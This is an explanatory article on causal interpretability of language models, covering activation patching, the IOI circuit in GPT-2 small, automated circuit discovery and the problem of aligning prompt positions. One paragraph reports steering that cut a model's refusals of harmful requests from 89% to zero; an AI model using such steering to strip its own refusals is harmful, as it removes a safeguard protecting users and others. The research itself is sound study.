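# Why causal interpretability of language models depends on templated prompts, and the attempts to do without them

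## How researchers test what a model's parts do

Researchers in causal interpretability change values inside a language model and measure the effect on its output to learn which parts of the model produce a given behaviour and how. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Observation alone is not enough, because an internal value may track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural without the model using it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the value by changing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

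The standard experiment, activation patching, needs two nearly identical prompts. Researchers usually make them from a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or numbers. As a result, most detailed findings about language models come from sentences with a few fixed structures.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A token's position is its index in the sequence. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each component in a layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and a residual stream of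 768 numbers per position.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then brings in information mostly from the positions with large weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

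After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

### Activation patching

After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, count it among the most studied tasks in the field.

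To patch, a researcher needs a second prompt that leads to a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do, since the natural next word is then "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, the values that its components compute along the way.
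2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

If the patch shifts the model's output towards "Mary", the overwritten activation carried information that affects the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the other components. The swap makes sense only if a given position plays the same role in both prompts.

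Researchers usually measure the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as the effect of the parts of the model that detect that a name should come next. The contributions of different components also roughly add up. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, while its contribution to the logit difference stays the same.

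To compare components, researchers rescale the result:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference in each run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour. With invented numbers, suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.0 and the patched run 1.9. Recovery is then (1.9 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 4.9 / 6.5, or about 0.75.

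A patch can raise this score without restoring anything. If it damaged the model so that it no longer preferred either name, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 3.0 / 6.5, or 0.46. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

A sweep of this kind can trace where information travels. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small one layer and one position at a time, on a nearly identical pair of IOI prompts. In the early layers, only the patch at the second mention of the subject (the second "John" above) restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token without passing through any position in between.

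The patches described so far insert a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the right answer breaks, which is called noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric and use toy circuits to show why. Suppose component C produces the right output only if both A and B have their clean values. Restoring A alone then doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either one breaks it. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either changes nothing because the other still has its clean value. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and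 B.

Denoising is also biased towards late components. A component in layer 10 of the clean run has received clean input from layers 0 to 9, so copying its output can restore the answer even when most of the computation happened in earlier layers.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching effect shows only that changing one component is sufficient to change the output, and that changing other components may work equally well. To claim that a component is necessary, researchers must say what would have happened on a specific input without it, and what else stays fixed. The paper still endorses testing in both directions as a practical step. This position also seems to fit the toy cases. If noising a component breaks the answer, the model was relying on that component on those prompts. If noising it changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant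 or may have a substitute.

The method has two origins. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from the statistics of treatment effects, where part of a drug's effect can pass through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects their health. The paper treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables between prompt and prediction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) called the swap an interchange intervention and used it to check a network against a hypothesised algorithm. If a network adds three numbers by first summing the first two, then moving that partial sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalises this into a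 theory of when a simple causal model describes a network.

### The IOI circuit of 2022

Patching one component at a time gives a list of parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to connect the parts into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects in the slots. Across 100,000 sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

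Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a finer variant of patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This let them distinguish a head's direct influence from influence that passes through other heads. They identified 26 attention heads and grouped them into seven classes.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads*, also at the second "John", produce much the same signal by attending to "went", the token after the first "John". *Previous token heads* have already copied information about the first "John" onto that token. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the three *name mover heads*, which directs their attention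 away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and raise its logit.

The remaining two classes were less expected. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the right answer's logit, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight *backup name mover heads* took over, as the substitutes did in the toy case.

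To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so a good score on this test evidently does not guarantee that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the logit differences that remained. These stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original logit difference.

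The account did yield a usable prediction, that repeating the other name should confuse the model if it relies on spotting the repeated name. Adding a filler sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle led GPT-2 small to prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. The circuit has served as a reference point ever since, although some later researchers, including Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, question whether a task has a single circuit.

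### Scoring a circuit and finding one automatically

Wang and colleagues reported faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, as a plain difference. Much later work uses a ratio, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference over a dataset, G the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit. To obtain m(C), the researcher runs the model on the clean prompts but gives everything outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. Everything is outside the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the model's score on the corrupted prompts, and the formula has the same form as the one for recovery. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −3.0 and the circuit 2.85, faithfulness is 5.85 / 6.5 = 0.9. Faithfulness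 can fall below 0. It can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that reduce the logit difference may score higher than the full model.

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so several groups have automated the search. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later one, for a total of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A node's input is the sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can corrupt a single edge by swapping one term in that sum.

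*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it inserts the corrupted value and measures how much the model's predictions change, using the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) averaged over the dataset. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task in which the model must complete a year span with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But each test requires new runs of the model, so large models, which have a great many edges, require many runs.

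Attribution patching avoids most of that cost. Nanda's idea was to treat the model as locally linear and estimate the effect of every patch from gradients, that is, from how steeply the output changes as each activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass then cover every component at once. For patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

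score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · g_v

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u in the clean and corrupted runs, and g_v is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of v.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives rough estimates of patching effects. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks.

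EAP can underrate an important edge if the output happens to be flat around the clean value. The gradient there is near zero, even though moving all the way to the corrupted value would change the answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG, named after the older technique of integrated gradients. It replaces the single gradient with an average over several points, five in practice, on the straight line between the corrupted and clean input vectors. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which plain EAP cannot use because KL divergence is at its minimum on the unaltered clean run and so has zero gradient there. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits.

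Each of these edge scores is for one pair of prompts. To find a circuit for a task, Syed and colleagues average each edge's absolute score over all pairs in the dataset and keep the highest-ranked edges. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers usually keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 0.8, on prompts held back for testing. ACDC averages the divergence instead of edge scores, but it also returns one circuit per dataset. Averaging hides differences between prompts. An edge that scores 0.6 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.3, the same as an edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt.

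Since the cut-off is arbitrary, Mueller and colleagues compare methods across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two scores, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using this score when the aim is to explain everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. On IOI in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.72, EAP 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Exact patching of every edge, which both methods approximate, scored 0.49, worse than either. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is partly because exact patching is slow, which forced them to use fewer prompts. They also note that it measures each edge on its own, and the effect of removing many edges together may not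 equal the sum of their separate effects.

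## Minimal pairs: what a contrast between two prompts can isolate

In the IOI example, the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one name. Two prompts that differ only in the factor under study form a minimal pair. The argument for using such pairs has three premises:

1. A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under some alternative, so an experiment needs an alternative.
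2. If the alternative differs in several factors, the experimenter cannot tell which of them produced the effect, so it should differ in only one.
3. A prompt does not come with such an alternative, so the experimenter has to write it.

The need for an alternative follows from the definition of a patching effect. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, writes the effect of patching a component c as

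effect = L(M with c set to c*) − L(M)

where M is the model's run on a prompt, L is a score of its output and c* is the value that replaces the component's own. The effect has no size until someone chooses c*. Setting a component to zero is a choice of alternative too, even though the experiment then has only one prompt.

The one-factor rule also holds up, but it has a drawback. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the rule with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark if the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", and the parts that represent the language if it is an Italian translation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also advises that the corrupted input should lose the relevant information and otherwise change as little as possible.

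However, the contrast leaves out everything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country. Similarly, an IOI pair can show how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not how it determines that a name should come next. Adding more pairs from the same template doesn't help, because the template holds these shared features constant.

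The claim that the experimenter must write the alternative is the weakest of the three. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, used a rule to select second prompts. It kept a candidate only if the model, given that candidate, scored the candidate's own closing token above the clean prompt's. A program can apply such a rule to thousands of prompts, but people still have to choose the candidates and the rule, or rely on someone else's choice, as MIB users do when they take the benchmark's fixed counterfactual inputs. The premise should therefore say only that someone must choose the contrast.

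### Several corruptions of one sentence

Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Researchers can corrupt it in several ways, most of which Heimersheim and Nanda list for a similar sentence:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Natural answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
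| Mary and John … Alice | Unclear | No name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … John | Unclear | Both earlier names, and no name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | Unclear | All the names, and no name repeats |

Here, changing one word alters more factors than changing three. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer and moves it from the first name in the sentence to the second, so a patch may restore the name, its position or both. Exchanging the two names throughout changes three words, but the correct answer is still the first name in the sentence.

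Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of replacement names matters on 500 IOI sentences. They counted a head as found if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced only the repeated name, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, both negative name movers and one of the three name movers. When they replaced the two earlier names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … John", they found all three name movers and both negative name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

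The circuit that Wang and colleagues described explains this. If only the repeated name changes, "Mary" and "John" both remain in the sentence, and the corrupted run lacks only the correct signal about which name to avoid. S-inhibition heads carry that signal, so restoring them helps. If "Alice and Bob" replace the earlier names, "Mary" appears nowhere in the corrupted prompt, so redirecting attention cannot bring it back, and only a head that writes the name itself can. A researcher who used just one of these corruptions would have found only half the circuit, so Zhang and Nanda advise corrupting different tokens in turn.

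A narrow contrast is also better for finding components than for checking a completed explanation of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with small variations, then confirming the hypothesised circuit with a wide set of prompts that varies everything it is supposed to handle.

Details that should be irrelevant can affect the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran EAP on IOI several times, changing only the names in the sentences, and found that the method was sensitive to them.

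### Noise, zeros and averages

Some methods don't need a second prompt. In a 2022 study of how language models recall facts, Meng and colleagues corrupted the clean prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this Gaussian noise method with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for related ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

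The two methods gave different results for where GPT-2 XL processes facts. With noise, patching groups of five adjacent MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported. With token replacement the peak was much weaker, and across group sizes the noise peaks were two to five times as high. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four.

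On IOI, Zhang and Nanda applied both methods to the repeated name. When they measured the effect by logit difference, noise revealed every head that token replacement did, plus one duplicate token head. When they used probability or KL divergence, noise revealed two S-inhibition heads instead of three and none of the three name movers, one of which token replacement had revealed. With these measures, noise also made a duplicate token head appear harmful to the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. On the task of completing a year span, the two methods mostly identified different heads, and those from token replacement agreed better with earlier work.

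Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on average. With token replacement, they behaved the same way but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended token replacement wherever possible, and noise only where tokens do not line up or have no suitable substitute. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had largely stopped using noise, in part because a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

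Zero ablation and mean ablation, which set a component to zero or to its average, remain common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation requires a set of prompts to average over, and that set becomes one side of the contrast. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, uses averages from the source language, so its effects are relative to that language. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template, which made the template part of their baseline.

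The choice between zero and the mean matters more for some models than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in grammar by setting them either to zero or to their mean, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2, which much of the older circuit work used. The average activations of these two models are often far from zero.

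Setting activations to zero can give a very different result from replacing them with activations from a paired prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, used EAP-IG to find an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit scored a perfect 1.00 when everything outside it took its value from the corrupted prompt, but 0.35 when everything outside it was set to zero. This is probably because the corrupted prompt is still an IOI sentence, so the rest of the model still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common, which zeros remove. If so, the perfect score means that the circuit accounts for the choice between two names, given a model that has already processed the rest of the sentence.

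Other findings also depend on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that when the replacement values came from other prompts, circuits in every model did slightly better on the group of inputs they were derived from than on other groups. This advantage was not statistically significant when the replacement values were averages, and it disappeared when they were zeros.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patching in values from a real second prompt can also produce a state the model would never reach by itself. Suppose that all of a model's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre. The paper proves that, in a simple setting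 of this kind, enough patches of single coordinates are certain to produce such points. Token replacement still has the advantage that the model starts from an ordinary sentence, but its internal state may not stay ordinary after the patch.

### How far the result depends on the contrast

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested what happens when the contrasting prompts are badly matched. They wanted to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding vectors to its residual stream. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream as a small number of active features, and looked for links between features in successive layers. They kept the links that occurred more often on target prompts, which show the behaviour, than on contrast prompts. The two sets of prompts were not matched pair by pair.

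One test on Gemma-2-2B kept the target prompts but replaced the contrast set. For toxicity, steering derived from the original contrast set of harmless web prompts lowered the average toxicity score by 0.167. Wikipedia text worked about as well, lowering it by 0.170. General web text lowered it by 0.118, even though its links had only a 7% overlap with the original ones.

The results were different for sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The original contrast gave a reduction of 0.070, but with Wikipedia or general web text the reduction was zero and none of the original links remained. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, because the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and comparing them with ordinary prose cannot separate the features of sycophancy from those of a multiple-choice question.

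However, a matching format does not seem to have been enough. A fresh contrast set from the same source as the original gave a reduction of only 0.014, below the 0.02 that the researchers elsewhere treat as noise. Reshuffling both the target and contrast prompts, though, gave 0.073. The test also covers only two behaviours in one small model, and it measures whether the vectors steer. Saadatinia and colleagues say that their links only approximate causal influence.

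*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It examines models that read a protein as a sequence of amino acids and fill in a hidden one. When a stretch of the protein occurs twice, the model can fill in the hidden amino acid from the other copy. To locate the circuit responsible, the researchers corrupted the other copy in four ways: replacing all its amino acids with chemically similar ones, replacing half with dissimilar ones, shuffling their order, or masking them all. As a check, they applied the same corruptions to an unrelated stretch at the same distance, which harmed the predictions much less.

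Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits from the other corruptions contained most of the same components. Circuits found with one corruption stayed about as faithful when the researchers tested them with another. Shuffling the copy instead recovered 83% of the individual neurons found using similar amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the contrast affects how compact a circuit is more than it affects the mechanism.

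These results are compatible because all four protein corruptions destroy the match between two copies and leave the rest of the sequence alone. The failed sycophancy contrasts changed the format and the subject along with the behaviour, and the two IOI corruptions removed different information. The evidence so far suggests that which factor a contrast removes matters more than how it removes it. Repeats in proteins are an unusually easy case, though, because a researcher can say exactly where the relevant information is and delete it without changing the length of the input.

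The search method's settings can add to the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran EAP-IG on the year-span task in a Llama model, then took replacement values from paired prompts instead of averages and combined scores with a median instead of a sum. The new circuit overlapped the reference circuit by less than 9%. Because both settings changed at once, the result does not show how much of the difference came from the contrast.

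### Behaviours with no natural pair

Sun observes that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability concerns tasks with a one-token answer. Researchers sometimes adapt a question so that it has one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches between prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", and adds the same list of permitted answers to both. The list makes the next token easy to score, but it changes the task from simply continuing a sentence to choosing from a list.

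Instruction following is harder to isolate with a minimal pair. Suppose a user asks for a polite summary of an article. Deleting "polite" shortens the prompt and still leaves an instruction to summarize. Changing it to "rude" leaves an instruction about tone in both prompts, so the comparison cancels out whatever the model uses to follow tone instructions in general. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) builds this second kind of contrast from prefixes such as "Answer with joy" and "Answer with anger", and looks for attention heads whose outputs point in the corresponding directions. This can identify heads that carry the requested emotion, but it is less informative about how the model comes to follow the request.

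Refusal is easier to isolate with a minimal pair. Saadatinia and colleagues compared the same harmful request with and without a system prompt that led the model to comply, and read the features at the first token of the answer, where a model typically commits to refusing. Steering with the result cut refusals from 89% to zero on 100 test prompts. The comparison keeps the content of the request fixed, but the behaviour must appear in a single early token.

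Long answers to different prompts rarely line up token by token. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched activations between long reasoning answers given under two different prompts. The prompts could differ in length, so the researchers matched positions by their place in the response. Patching two sets of tokens together recovered 16% of the difference in predictions, measured by KL divergence, in a Gemma 4 model and 19% in a DeepSeek reasoning model. Random sets of the same size recovered much less, so the chosen tokens matter, but more than four fifths of the difference remains unexplained.

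For answers of several tokens, Sun proposes adding up the effect of a patch on each one:

effect = Σᵢ KL(P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_patched(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the expected answer, P is the model's normal prediction and P_patched is its prediction after the patch. At each step, the researcher supplies the expected tokens up to that point. This keeps the amount of computation small, but if a patch would have changed the third word and therefore the rest of the answer, the sum does not capture that change. Capturing it would require averaging over the answers the model might give, and the computation needed grows quickly as they get longer.

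The problem is worse when a model acts as an agent, for example by searching files and running programs, because each action changes what the model reads next. If a small change to the task leads the model to open a different file, the two runs soon contain different text and no longer differ in only one factor. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first action that differs, but then they study just one decision out of a long sequence.

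Sun handles open-ended answers with clean-to-clean patching, which takes the alternative from the model's own run. The researcher lets the model answer a prompt, then runs it on the prompt with padding tokens (blank fillers) added so that the prompt and the answer have the same length. Finally, the researcher runs the model on its answer while patching in activations from the padded run. If a patch makes the model much less likely to produce the answer it gave, the patched component was necessary for that answer. The researcher doesn't have to write a second prompt or decide what the right answer would have been.

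Sun used the method to study how models judge whether statements about sport are plausible, such as a statement that a footballer scored a touchdown. The dataset has no obvious subtasks, so Sun split it at random into five parts and compared the importance of each edge across them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the edge scores agreed more closely across parts when the prompts led the model to reason step by step before answering.

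Clean-to-clean patching still requires an alternative, but the alternative no longer has to differ in only one factor. The alternative to the answer is no answer, which differs from it in subject, grammar, format and reasoning at once. A component necessary for processing any English sentence can therefore score as highly as one that stores facts about football. Long runs of padding are also unlike the text a model usually processes, which raises the same worry Zhang and Nanda had about noise.

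## Aligned positions: why the two prompts must match token by token

Positions are aligned when the same token index plays the same role in every prompt being compared.

Researchers need the clean and corrupted prompts in a pair to line up token by token so that they can patch at a given position. To average results over a dataset, they also need the pairs to line up with one another.

Suppose that every word is one token and that a researcher wants to patch between these two sentences:

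| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | The | war | lasted | from | 1453 | |
| Second sentence | The | Black | Plague | lasted | from | 1353 |

The extra word in "Black Plague" shifts every later word one position to the right, so position 5 holds a year in the first sentence and "from" in the second. Copying the activation at position 5 from the first run into the second replaces the model's processing of "from" with its processing of a year, and leaves 1353 untouched at position 6. If the output changes, the researcher can't tell whether the new year or the missing "from" is responsible.

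The researcher could instead give each sentence its own corrupted version, changing 1453 to 1401 and 1353 to 1301. The tokens within each pair then line up, so every patch swaps activations between corresponding tokens. But averaging by position over the two pairs is still misleading. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.6 at the year and none anywhere else. The average effect is 0.3 at position 5 and 0.3 at position 6, as if the head had half the effect at each position.

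Whether prompts line up also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-2 splits a year such as 1741 into "17" and "41", which suits the year-span task, where the prompt ends with "17" and the model supplies the last two digits. Llama-3 splits the same year into "174" and "1". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 small gave a valid answer to all of these prompts and Llama-3-8B to none, presumably because Llama-3 has rarely seen one two-digit token follow another.

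### The cost of matching lengths

The simplest way to align a pair is to allow only corruptions that keep the number of tokens the same, as Rai and colleagues did on all four of their tasks. This rules out many experiments. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged input, damaged prompts in several ways but could patch only those with replaced or misspelled words, because its other corruptions, dropout and distractors, changed the number of tokens. Even some of the replaced and misspelled prompts differed in length from their originals, and the study had to exclude those pairs. The same limit applies if a language model writes the pairs.

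The loss can be large. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer what a drug does from part of its name, such as the "-cillin" in "ampicillin". They compared four versions of each name: the real one, one with an invented stem ("dimicillin"), one with an invented ending, and one with both parts invented ("dimiglimto"). Ten sets of invented parts for each of 653 drugs gave 6,530 sets of four names.

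For activation patching, Mo and colleagues kept a set only if its four names all had the same number of tokens and its four full prompts did too. They had already matched the invented parts to the real ones by number of letters, but names of the same length can still split into different numbers of tokens. They also required the model to give the target answer a probability at least 0.1 higher for the real name than for the fully invented one. This left 168 sets covering 56 endings, less than 3% of the original number.

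The probability requirement explains part of this drop. In a similar but stricter check on multiple-choice questions, one of the two patched models, OLMo-3-7B, showed no reliable difference between real and invented names for 384 of the 653 drugs. That would still leave 269 drugs, so length matching probably removed many of them.

Filtering by length can also bias the sample, because it keeps only drugs whose names split into tokens in a convenient way. Mo and colleagues found no significant correlation between how a name splits and how much a model relies on its ending, which makes a serious bias less likely. In the patching experiments, restoring a real ending had its strongest effects at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. Matching lengths within each set had not aligned the sets with one another, so the researchers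 averaged these effects across positions with the same role, such as the last token of the name.

Some researchers keep prompt pairs of unequal length and match their positions by other means. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied choices between rewards at different times, where a longer time or a larger amount can take more tokens to write. It lined up the fixed headings in its prompts, such as "SITUATION" and "CONSTRAINT", and mapped the tokens between them proportionally. If a passage runs from position 40 to 50 in one prompt and from 40 to 55 in the other, position 44 maps to position 46. This keeps each patch within the right part of the prompt, although the matched words may still play different roles. The method works only because the prompts follow a strict template.

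Another option is padding. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, added blank tokens to each segment of the shorter prompt until the segments matched in length. Padding can change the model's answer, so the study discarded samples whose logit difference was above 5 or below −5 after padding. This method therefore shrinks the dataset too.

### Ignoring position

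When the prompts in a dataset don't align token by token, researchers usually give each component or edge a single score for the whole prompt. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept positions separate only for templated data, where matching positions play the same role, and averaged the effects at each position across examples. For other data, they summed each effect over all positions before averaging across examples. EAP, as Syed and colleagues introduced it, also produces circuits that ignore position.

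Summing an edge's effects across positions can hide its importance. An edge with an effect of +0.4 at one position and −0.4 at another has a total of zero, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.01 at a single position. A faithfulness test may not reveal the omission, because if the effects simply add, removing the edge at every position leaves the output unchanged. The resulting explanation would still lack two of the model's larger computations.

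Summing an edge's effects across positions can also make minor edges look important. An edge with an effect of 0.05 at each of 12 positions totals 0.6, so it ranks above an edge with an effect of 0.5 at the one position that matters.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of their scores, then by the sum of the absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for the same method on different subsets of the data. To measure the bias towards minor edges, they ranked the edges by total score over all positions, then by the largest score at any one position. These lists differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the same method on different subsets. In both comparisons, the lists still shared more than four fifths of their edges, and the differences do not show which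 ranking is better.

A circuit that ignores position also leaves out much of what researchers want to know. For IOI, it would list the heads and their connections, but not which heads act at the second "John" and which act at the end of the sentence.

### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which treats each component as a separate node at every position. On one version of IOI, this increases GPT-2 small's graph from 32,491 edges to about 593,000 on average. Llama-3-8B's graph has about 25.7 million edges on the same prompts.

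PEAP scores edges within a position as EAP does. It also scores connections between positions, which run through attention heads. A head computes a query at the position where it acts, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much attention each position receives, and the values are the information the head brings in.

To score one of these connections, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its corrupted version and recomputes the head's output. It then estimates the effect on the metric, usually the logit difference:

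score = (z′_h − z_h) · g_h

where z_h is the head's normal output, z′_h is its output after the replacement, and g_h is the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. A high score for a key means that the earlier token affects where the head attends. A high score for a value means that the token affects what the head brings in.

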